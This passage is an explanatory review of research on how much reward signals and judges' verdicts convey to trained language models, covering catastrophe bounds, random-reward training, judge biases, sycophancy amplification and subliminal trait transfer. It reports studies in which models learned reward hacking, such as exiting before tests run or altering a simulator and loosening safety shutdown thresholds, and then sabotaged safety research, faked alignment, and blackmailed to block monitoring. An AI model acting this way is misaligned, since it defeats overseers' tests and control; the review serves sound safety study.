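In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that some values take an impractically large number of bits to convey. They consider a designer who wants an AI agent to produce good outcomes. The designer's true reward function, r*, gives a value to every possible outcome but is too complicated to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy, r̂, such as a formula or a reward model fitted to human choices. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward.

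The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits the proxy contains about what the designer wants. If the designer conveys those wishes in a fixed-length message, the message must contain at least that many bits.

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe in their model using two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, and it does little good or harm. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over. The second is a highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward. It does far worse, because it rearranges the world for a purpose unrelated to anything the designer wants. The safety threshold, V†, lies between these two levels of performance, and anything below it counts as catastrophic.

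Their main theorem states that if the capable agent performs at or above the threshold, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) · KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximizes the best proxy that contains no information about the designer's wishes. The KL term is the divergence between two biased coins with the probabilities shown, and is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome. The attainability, p_att, is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome.

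The attainability term is needed because the designer must write the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If all outcomes are sorted into a million groups and only one group turns out to be attainable, the agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For the choice to be safe, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, and each of those groups adds the number of bits given by the KL term. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for V̄ + σ̄/2 and an attainability of one in a million, the KL term is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, about 12 times the limit for the mathematics run. With an attainability of one in a billion, it needs at least 4 billion bits.

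Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests, it might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so the code still passes. A designer who noticed this trick could rule it out, but there are too many others to list in advance.

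The theorem makes the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that the designer dislikes a blackout on Monday reveals nothing about whether they dislike one on Tuesday. A second theorem lets similar outcomes share a reward, but still assumes that the rewards of different groups are independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays large because outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their argument seems doubtful for broad groups. If one group contained every future in which the grid keeps running safely, a capable agent could usually reach at least one of them. With an attainability of one half, the bound in the example above would fall from 4 million bits to 8 bits.

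The agent in the theorem is also an extremely capable optimizer with a fixed objective. The same work considers weaker optimization, where a penalty keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour. In that case, for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy within that limit that improves on the uninformed baseline, provided that some of the baseline policies are better than others. This is a formal counterpart of tilting, where a little information helps as long as the optimization is not too strong.

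The theorem concerns the path from a designer to a proxy reward, not from a judge to a policy. Applied to a judge, it supports the view that verdicts cannot convey everything the judge values. That isn't very reassuring, because the developer's intended standard has to be conveyed through the same verdicts, so a policy might acquire neither the judge's full values nor the developer's. The argument also doesn't show that harmful dispositions need long descriptions, since in this model the catastrophic outcome occurs when the proxy contains no information at all.

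### Why a few bits can have large effects

One bit from a judge can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Suppose a model already contains a switch for flattery, and the judge's verdict determines whether it is turned on. If the model used to flatter in one answer out of 1,000 and now does so every time, the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is about 10 bits per answer. Over a million independent answers, that adds up to about 10 million bits, of which the judge supplied one and the rest was already in the model.

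The essay that replied to Ord and Patel argues that a verdict provides few bits but all of them concern the task, while most of the bits from pre-training help to predict incidental words. Its evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though the text is the same. It compares the effect to lowering the learning rate late in pre-training, which reduces noise and can produce a sudden improvement.

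According to the essay, reinforcement learning can only make changes that are a few bits away from the starting model, so it can sharpen a skill the model already has but could not teach it a language from scratch. Consistent with this, Morris and colleagues report that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, perhaps because they start with more of the necessary ability. The essay is explicitly speculative, though, and contains no measurements.

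Selection is an even simpler way for a few bits to have a large effect. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of N finished training runs conveys at most log₂ N bits about the standard that guided the choice, as long as the runs contain no information about it. They also point out that a single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. In one of their experiments, eight runs from the same checkpoint averaged about 40% accuracy at the end, and the best reached 77.5%. Someone who knew the correct answers could have gained more than 37 points over the average by picking the best run, a choice that conveys at most 3 bits.

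The same applies to a judge's tastes. If training happens to produce one policy that flatters and another that doesn't, the judge needs only one bit to choose which to release.

### Training on coin flips

Those eight runs had no judge. Mao and colleagues replaced the verdict on each answer with a fair coin toss, so correct and wrong answers were equally likely to receive a reward. They prove that such a reward has zero mutual information with correctness. Swapping in a different answer key would leave the distribution of trained models unchanged, provided nobody uses the key to make decisions during training.

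Rewards assigned by coin flip can change a model. The raw policy gradient is zero on average, because swapping heads and tails reverses the update for any set of answers. But a single run uses only one sequence of flips, so its updates don't cancel exactly. They push the model in random directions, and which directions are likely depends on the model and the answers it writes. Some of these pushes strengthen behaviour that happens to be useful.

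The results varied greatly with the starting point. At the end of pre-training, OLMo-2 7B solved 2.5% of the synthetic arithmetic problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. After a further 5 billion tokens of training on a more task-focused mixture of text, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

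To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text, Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same coin flips. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint reached 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%. The average gains were much smaller, at 4.5 points for the later checkpoint and 0.6 for the earlier one.

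Another test used random tokens in place of the arithmetic questions. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted mathematical behaviour that the random updates could then strengthen.

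Earlier work on random rewards was harder to interpret. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, while random rewards led to small, unstable gains at best.

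Mao and colleagues also used newly generated problems, so memorized answers cannot easily explain their larger gains. But OLMo-2's later training included similar word problems, and the model was probably familiar with the method. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of these gains as an open question and lists a side effect of the training algorithm as another possible cause.

Although these experiments measured accuracy rather than values, they show that training on verdicts can change a model's behaviour a lot without conveying any information about the judge. If a policy flatters more after training with the café judge, some of the increase might have occurred with any judge, or with rewards assigned by coin flip. An experimenter can check this by training other copies of the model on random rewards and comparing how much they flatter.

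### Narrow rewards and broad changes

Training sometimes changes behaviour that the reward didn't score. One well-studied example starts with reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. A model asked to write a program might make it exit before the tests run, so that no test can fail. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed such tricks. The models learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that results from narrow training.

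Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with little training. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, described the possible tricks in the prompt, and trained the model for 24 steps of four problems each. Even with 64 attempts per problem, the group size in the original GRPO experiments, this would come to only about 6,100 pass-or-fail verdicts. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also scored higher on tests of misalignment, such as whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

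The judge's values cannot explain this change, because the judge was a set of software tests, which have no preferences about blackmail. A malicious person who passed and failed the same programs would have produced the same training, so the verdicts contain no information about which of the two judges gave them.

The wider change must therefore come from the policy, probably from an association learned in pre-training between cheating and other bad conduct. Jose and Stastny tested this by changing the context while rewarding the same tricks. When they told the model in the prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat but became hardly more misaligned than models that had never cheated. They note that another replication found no measurable benefit from such prompts. They also created a new association by training the model, before reinforcement learning,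 on about 19,000 synthetic documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After this model learned to cheat, it reasoned this way much more often on unrelated ethical questions. The original model showed no such shift after the same reinforcement learning.

Associations already in the model were harder to remove. When Jose and Stastny instead trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers, it described the practice more favourably. Yet after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the models trained without these documents. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, so the strength of these effects elsewhere is unknown.

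*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar effect when the judge was a language model. The researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A score carries little information, so Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" and that the model may already represent it.

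Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and found a direction in its internal activations that corresponded to toxic characters. Strengthening that direction in the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, made it misaligned too. In a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

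However, a narrow reward doesn't always have such broad effects. When the same researchers studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they saw more deception and sabotage of oversight but no general misalignment.

These results complicate the distinction between tilting and copying. If a judge's values form a familiar bundle, a few verdicts about one part may be enough for the policy to adopt the rest. A judge that favors flattery might also avoid disagreement and play down risks, as many flatterers do. Twenty bits that identify "flatterer" could then reproduce thousands of the judge's trade-offs, and the policy would look like a copy although most of the pattern came from pre-training. But if the judge favored flattery and was unusually frank about risks, the policy could learn to flatter from the same few bits and play down risks because flatterers usually do, unless enough of the verdicts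 depended on frankness to correct it.

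## How much of a verdict reflects the judge's own values

A policy can learn its judge's tastes, such as a preference for frankness about risks, only from verdicts that depend on them. Many verdicts don't. If one café answer points out the rent error and the other misses it, any competent judge picks the correct one, so the policy can't learn from that choice whether the judge likes praise.

### Splitting a verdict into parts

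A judge's score for an answer y to a prompt x can be treated as a sum of three terms:

score = s(x, y) + v_J(x, y) + noise

The shared part, s, reflects the intended standard, and the idiosyncratic part, v_J, is this judge's stable departure from it. In the café example, both correct answers have a shared part of 0.80, and praise adds 0.02 to the idiosyncratic part.

Averaging over many judges cancels noise and biases that differ from judge to judge, but not biases they share. If every available judge scores praise too highly, the average score will also be too high. A developer who looks only for disagreements between judges will miss this bias.

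The information in a verdict splits in a similar way. Let V be the verdict on a pair of answers, D the pair itself and J the judge. Then

H(V) = I(V; D) + I(V; J | D) + H(V | D, J)

Here I(V; D) is the part of the verdict that anyone could predict from the answers, I(V; J | D) is the information the verdict gives about the judge once the answers are known, and H(V | D, J) is noise.

Suppose 90% of the pairs contain one correct café answer and one incorrect one, the other 10% are ties, and the answers appear in random order. On ties, the judge picks the flattering answer either 55% or 45% of the time, and the two kinds of judge are equally likely. Each verdict then has 1 bit of entropy. About 0.9 bits reflect which answer is correct, 0.099 bits are noise, and 0.0007 bits reflect the judge's taste. The ceiling of one bit per verdict is about 1,400 times the amount that reflects the judge's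 taste.

### Evidence from a weak bias

Even such small amounts add up if the bias is consistent. On a tied pair, a judge with a 55% preference for flattery is 1.1 times as likely as an indifferent judge to pick the flattering answer, and 0.9 times as likely to pick the plain one. On average, each tied comparison therefore supplies

0.55 · log₂ 1.1 + 0.45 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.0072 bits

of evidence for the preference, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

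Singling out flattery from a million equally likely preferences takes 20 bits, and therefore roughly 2,800 tied comparisons. By then the odds on flattery have risen from one in a million to about even, though chance can easily shift the total by 7 or 8 bits either way. In a run with 320,000 comparisons, which matches the number of verdicts in the mathematics run, fewer than 1% of the pairs would have to be ties to reach 2,800.

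This figure is idealized because it assumes that the evidence is weighed perfectly, which gradient descent does not do, and that all the other preferences predict an even split on these pairs. Real preferences overlap. A judge that likes long answers will also tend to pick flattering ones, because praise adds words. If the flattering answer is shorter in a tenth of the ties, only those ties help distinguish the two preferences, and reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 3,400 ties in all. If the flattering answer is always longer, the ties cannot distinguish the two preferences, however many there are.

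Whether the judge favors flattery is a yes-or-no question, so even a million ties can supply at most 1 bit of information about it. Evidence for a hypothesis has no such limit, and the same ties supply about 7,200 bits of it, nearly all of which makes a near-certain conclusion more certain. Verdicts can therefore leave almost no doubt about the judge's taste even when only a few bits pass from judge to policy.

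The evidence in each comparison rises with roughly the square of the judge's bias, so a larger bias means far fewer comparisons are needed. Reaching 20 bits takes about 690 ties if the judge picks the flattering answer 60% of the time, and about 70 if it does so 80% of the time.

### How strong real judges' biases are

The 55% figure is invented, but it can be compared with real measurements. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the sycophancy, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each pair.

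People picked the sycophantic answer about half the time, so by their standards the pairs were close to ties. Three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked it about 75–85% of the time. At 80%, each comparison supplies about 0.28 bits of evidence, nearly 40 times as much as in the café example. All three models had this bias, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed it.

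Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models trained on preference data, which had different biases from the other judges. They chose the flattering answer about as often as people did. But they often chose vague answers and unnecessary jargon, and on those pairs their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

Written instructions don't remove such differences. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the full text of the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and asked each model to rank candidate answers by the constitution's principles. They had also turned the constitution into a rubric of 329 separately scored behaviors and used 89 of them. They fitted a weight to each of these behaviors to estimate what drove each model's rankings.

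Sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma 3 12B's rankings, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Each model also did its own rubric scoring, so part of the difference may come from how the models identify sycophancy rather than how much weight they give it in their rankings.

Some of a judge's values come from pre-training. A reward model usually starts as a language model, which developers then train on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. The researchers posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement,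 such as "success", while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were medium-sized, with averages 0.40–0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). The original language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words.

To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap between them narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In other runs, overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both. These tests used one-word answers, and the researchers did not train policies on the scores.

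If such leanings do reach a policy, the number of human verdicts limits only part of what it can learn. That number still limits what the policy can learn about the people who gave the verdicts, but the policy can also learn the reward model's own bias toward "freedom" or "love", which those people may not share. Every answer the reward model scores gives the policy another chance to learn that bias.

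### What the policy never writes

A judge can only evaluate the answers that the policy writes, so a value can affect the policy only if it distinguishes between sampled answers. If all the answers to a prompt contain praise, or none do, the judge's preference for praise has no effect for that prompt. The need for answers that differ in the relevant way is called coverage.

The rarer a behavior is, the fewer groups of answers contain an example for the judge to score. If one answer in 1,000 is flattering, about 6% of groups of 64 answers contain a flattering one. If only one in a million is, a run with 10,000 prompts and 64 attempts at each will more likely than not contain no flattery at all. But once a few flattering answers appear and the judge prefers them, the policy writes more of them, so the judge has more flattering answers to score later in training.

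Researchers studying the transfer of a bias often have to make sure that the model's samples include answers that show it. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) tried to train a model to insert an odd string of characters. They found that reinforcement learning could not teach this habit if the untrained model almost never produced the string, because the higher reward was then almost never given, so they told the model in the prompt to insert it. Gaebler and colleagues likewise found that repeated samples from one model varied too little, and they used extra instructions to get answers on both sides of each question. Such experiments may therefore overstate how easily a bias spreads through a model's ordinary answers.

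Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a formal way to compare kinds of feedback on this point. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C, made by someone who tends to pick the better options:

P(c | r, C) = exp(r(c)/τ) / Σ exp(r(c′)/τ)

The sum runs over all the options c′ in C, r(c) is the reward of the behavior that option c represents, and τ measures how erratic the choices are. With two options and τ equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Kinds of feedback differ in the set C. For a comparison, C contains the two answers shown, and for a demonstration, it contains everything the judge could have written.

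Their example is a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the choice can show whether the person minds the robot crossing the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. Demonstrating a path around the rug to the goal gives information about both, because the person could also have shown a path that missed the goal. When rewards are weighted sums of features, a comparison halves the space of possible rewards, and in this example a demonstration leaves less than half.

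In the café case, a comparison between two flattering answers gives no evidence about whether the judge likes flattery. If the judge writes a plain answer itself, that is evidence that it doesn't, because it could have added praise. However, Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner has to guess which options the judge was choosing from. A judge that would have loved a compliment but didn't think of one would write the same plain answer.

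### Different values behind the same verdicts

Even with perfect coverage and unlimited data, verdicts may fit more than one set of values. Researchers call this an identifiability problem. For example, as with the uniform leniency described earlier, a judge that despises cafés and takes half a point off every answer to a prompt about them trains the same policy as one that loves cafés. The rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) have the same effect for any function c of the prompt x alone.

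In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using various kinds of data. They studied an agent that takes a sequence of actions and receives a reward at each step. For instance, no kind of data on this agent's behavior reveals the reward for situations the agent can never reach.

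One of their results is that an erratic judge can reveal more about its values than a consistent one. If a judge always picks the flattering answer, its verdicts show that it ranks flattery higher but not by how much. If it picks the flattering answer 55% of the time, the rate shows that the preference is slight. This works only if there are enough verdicts to estimate the rate and the judge's errors follow the assumed model, in which close calls produce more mistakes.

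Demonstrations also don't fully reveal the judge's values, even though they contain far more text. Skalse and colleagues found that the behavior of a demonstrator who always acts optimally is more ambiguous than almost any other source they considered. It shows which actions are best but not how the others compare. If the judge's café answer mentions only the rent error, a reader can't tell whether the judge would rather add a compliment or a warning about the location.

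Another difficulty is that demonstrators make mistakes. Citing Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), Skalse and colleagues describe learning from demonstrations as inverting a model of how the expert plans, so the inferred values depend on that model. If a judge opens its answer with praise, the text alone doesn't show whether the judge values praise or has a habit of praising that it would not reward in anyone else's answer.

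This ambiguity is harmless if all the values that fit the data lead to the same behavior, but it can matter a great deal when circumstances change. Skalse and colleagues prove that for many kinds of data, a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment can be almost arbitrary in another where actions have different consequences. Something similar could happen to the café policy. If every training prompt contains a mistake, a judge that favors praise and a judge that favors softening bad news may give identical verdicts. They would disagree about a plan with no mistakes, but the policy has received no verdicts on such plans, so its behavior there depends on its pre-training, and it could end up with a value its judge doesn't have.

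### What optimization does with a small bias

How strongly the policy acts on what the verdicts reveal depends largely on the KL penalty. The ideal policy described earlier gives each answer its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled. If two answers differ in reward by b, then

new odds = starting odds · exp(b/β)

A bias of 0.1 in favor of flattery has the following effects:

| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattery rate if it starts at 50% | Flattery rate if it starts at 1% |
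|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 51% | 1.05% |

A judge with a bias b of 0.1 picks the flattering answer in 52.5% of ties, and a policy that starts at 50% ends up matching the judge when the penalty β is 1. When β is higher, the policy favors flattery less than the judge does. Only the ratio b/β matters, so we can't tell from the policy's behavior whether the bias was strong and the penalty heavy, or the bias weak and the penalty light.

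Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general formula for how much a behavior increases. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that flatter, and let w_F and w_P be the averages of exp(r/β) over its flattering and plain answers. Then

change in flattery rate = p(1 − p)(w_F − w_P) / (p·w_F + (1 − p)·w_P)

The factor p(1 − p) is the effect of coverage. It is zero when the flattery rate p is 0 or 1, so the rate does not change in those cases. When w_F is 7.4 times w_P, a flattery rate of 50% rises by 38 percentage points, but a rate of 0.1% rises by only about 0.6 points.

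Shapira and colleagues also point out a less obvious consequence of the formula. When the penalty is strong, the direction of the change depends on whether flattering or plain answers score higher on average. When the penalty is weak, it can depend on a few answers with exceptional scores. Suppose every plain answer scores 0.5, while 95% of flattering answers score 0.4 and the other 5% score 1.0. Flattering answers then score lower on average. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.94. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by nearly 8 because the few flattering answers that score 1.0 dominate, so the policy learns to flatter even though the judge usually scores flattery lower.

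Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

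They then used a reward model to choose the best of N answers from a language model. A larger N led to more sycophantic answers on questions where agreement scored higher, and fewer on the others. So the same optimization can strengthen or weaken a habit, depending on the scores. Best-of-N selection uses only the rank of the scores, so all else being equal, a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 1.

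### How much reaches the policy

*Behavioral Canaries* is one of the few papers to measure the same bias in both a reward model and the policy it trained. Chen and colleagues wanted to help outsiders detect whether a company was secretly training on its users' documents. An auditor would put a random code in some documents and, whenever the code was present, give slightly better feedback to answers that contained a particular odd string. If the company trained on these documents, its model should become more likely to write the string when the code was present.

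In Chen and colleagues' tests, 1% of the examples contained the code, and the string changed the chance of approval by about 10 percentage points. The reward models learned this pattern. When the code was present, they scored answers containing the string higher by 0.48 on a question-answering dataset and 0.53 on a dataset of meeting summaries. After training with PPO or GRPO, the code raised the policy's log-probability of the string by only 0.08 and 0.12 nats respectively. Dividing these increases by the reward models' score differences, Chen and colleagues conclude that 17–23% of the reward model's bias reached the policy, and they describe reinforcement learning as a "lossy transmission process".

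That percentage is hard to interpret because it compares a difference in reward with a difference in log-probability, which are on different scales. The KL coefficient, β, converts between them, and in these experiments it was 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO. If the string really gave an answer an advantage of 0.48, the ideal policy would raise that answer's log-odds by 12 to 48 nats. Less than 1% of that possible effect appeared, which is unsurprising because training made only one pass through the data and few examples contained the code.

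Another weakness of the reward model's figure is that it compares the score of the same answer with and without the code, whereas a policy learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If the code raised every answer's score by the same amount, the figure would rise, but the policy would learn nothing from the increase. Chen and colleagues adjusted the feedback to keep the average reward similar with and without the code, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

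The 0.08-nat increase in the policy makes the string about 8% more likely, which no user would notice. But by averaging over many prompts, an auditor could identify 67% of the question-answering policies that had trained on the marked documents, while wrongly flagging 10% of those that hadn't. The effect varied a lot between training runs, and it almost disappeared when only 0.1% of the examples contained the code. The policies were small, with about 2 billion parameters or fewer.

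Gaebler and colleagues found a much more visible effect with a stronger bias. They asked models to recommend one of two jobs for a person, one mostly held by women and the other mostly by men, and changed only the person's name and pronouns. They took 400 preference judgments on such recommendations and altered a growing share to favor the job that fit the gender stereotype, until every judgment did. They trained five existing reward models on these judgments, had each select the better of two answers for 2,000 new prompts, and fine-tuned a policy on the selected answers.

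The more biased the judgments, the more often the policies recommended stereotypical jobs. The bias also spread to a task the judgments had not covered. When asked to suggest a film for a friend, the policies more often chose one that people of the friend's gender had rated higher. This is probably because the model already associated the two kinds of stereotype, much as the models that learned to cheat on coding tests already associated cheating with other misconduct.

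When a rubric supplied the reward instead, the same biased judgments had little effect. The rubric had an item for whether the model treated people differently by gender, but none for which gender it favored in which job. Its weights could therefore penalize discrimination but could barely represent a preference for the stereotype. This is an application of the data processing inequality, since a reward can't transmit a preference that its features don't record.

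These policies learned by imitating selected answers rather than by reinforcement learning, and the researchers note that stronger optimization might produce different results. But the model being fine-tuned wrote the answers itself, so the altered judgments could affect the policy only by determining which answers were kept. The 400 judgments could carry at most 400 bits of information, which was enough to change the policies' recommendations about both jobs and films.

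## Experiments in which a trait passed through scores alone

In the job recommendation experiments, the bias was visible in the answers, which showed which job the model had recommended to whom. Two studies from 2026 removed this connection between the bias and the answers. The policy wrote only lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge that had been given a preference for a particular animal scored them. The researchers then checked whether the policy's own animal preferences had changed.

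Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning and first saw it in models that imitated a teacher's text. Here the policy trained only on its own text, so the trait could reach it only through the judge's evaluations.

### Choosing among number sequences

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one as the policy and one as the judge. A typical prompt listed three numbers and asked for up to ten more. The policy wrote five continuations of each prompt, and the researchers discarded any that broke the prompt's rules. They then measured how probable each continuation was for the judge under two sets of instructions. One told the judge that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, and the other only that it was a helpful assistant:

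preference score = log P(continuation | cat instructions) − log P(continuation | neutral instructions)

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The researchers built datasets of 50,000 such pairs. They trained on up to 10,000 examples with supervised fine-tuning, which used only the preferred answers, or up to 30,000 with DPO. In a swapped condition, they exchanged the preferred and rejected answers, which should push the policy away from cats if the labels carry the trait. They also trained a control policy on pairs chosen by a judge with neutral instructions, and repeated the experiment with lions and pandas.

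The researchers asked the policies 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite of five animals and recorded the probability of each option. The table shows how far the probability of the judge's animal moved relative to the control, apparently in percentage points.

| Animal | Training | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Fine-tuning | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 |
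| Cat | DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | Fine-tuning | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 |
| Lion | DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | Fine-tuning | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 |
| Panda | DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

All twelve shifts went in the expected direction, but their size varied widely. DPO had roughly ten times the effect of fine-tuning for cats and about the same effect for pandas. Fine-tuning followed by DPO had a total effect of 6.57 for cats, 12.13 for lions and 4.48 for pandas.

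In a second round, each trained policy wrote new continuations for the judge to label. The traits strengthened only with fine-tuning, although the abstract reports that they strengthen over repeated rounds. With fine-tuning, the total effect rose to 1.92 for cats, 3.72 for lions and 1.92 for pandas. With DPO, it fell to 8.24, 9.58 and 0.18, and the panda result partly reversed. The policy with swapped labels gave pandas a higher probability than the control did on 56% of the questions, while the policy with normal labels did so on only 40%.

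The control policy is also an imperfect baseline. With neutral instructions in both places, the preference score is always zero, so the researchers chose the control's pairs by plain likelihood. The control therefore learned to write more typical number sequences, which the other policies' training did not particularly encourage. Comparing the policies trained on normal and swapped labels avoids this problem because both trained on the same pairs.

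### How many bits the labels carried

Magistrali and colleagues describe their labels as transmitting one bit per sample. That would be right if the judge had chosen between two given continuations. But it picked the best and the worst of five, and there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to do that, so each label could carry up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The 30,000 pairs used for DPO could carry about 130,000 bits. Fine-tuning used only the best continuation, which carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for a total of some 23,000 bits. (Both figures are slightly lower for prompts on which the researchers had discarded a continuation.)

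The correction doesn't undermine the main result, because 4.3 bits is still very little compared with a written answer. But the labels were also unusual because subtracting the score under neutral instructions removed nearly everything that an ordinary judge would also have liked or disliked about a sequence, leaving mostly the effect of the word "cat" in the instructions. Ordinary training doesn't include this subtraction, so the judge's peculiarities are only one of many influences on its scores.

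### Full scores in ordinary reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a trait could be passed on without the subtraction. They trained two small policies, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with a standard version of GRPO that included a KL penalty. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, given a favourite animal either by an instruction such as "You love elephants" or by fine-tuning on 400 questions about preferences.

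The policy wrote lists of invented words or lists of numbers with two decimal places, and any list that broke the format or contained the animals' names received the lowest score in its group. The judge scored each list by its log-likelihood, which measures how likely the judge itself would be to write it. Since the judge was nearly the same model as the policy, its scores mostly rewarded lists that were already typical of the policy. Each run lasted 80 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight lists per prompt, or 20,480 scores in total.

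There were 48 combinations of the two policies, the two ways of planting the trait, the two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two combinations because the untrained policy broke the format too often.

They used pairs of animals because training changes a policy's preferences for many reasons that have nothing to do with the judge's favourite. For every run with a judge that preferred sloths, for example, they trained a second policy from the same starting weights and on the same prompts, with a judge that preferred lemurs. They then measured

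B = average over 40 questions of [log P(sloth) − log P(lemur)]

S = ½ · [(change in B with the sloth judge) − (change in B with the lemur judge)]

B is the policy's preference for sloths over lemurs, and S is the part of its change that depends on the judge. In one cell, B fell by 0.59 with the sloth judge and by 0.77 with the lemur judge. Both policies moved toward lemurs, but the one trained with the sloth judge moved less, so S was about +0.09. Someone who saw only the sloth judge's run would have concluded that the judge's preference for sloths had made the policy favor them less.

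Across the cells, the movement shared by both policies varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as S did, so Kim and Choi repeated each pair of runs with 8 to 28 random seeds.

### Four stages between the judge and the answer

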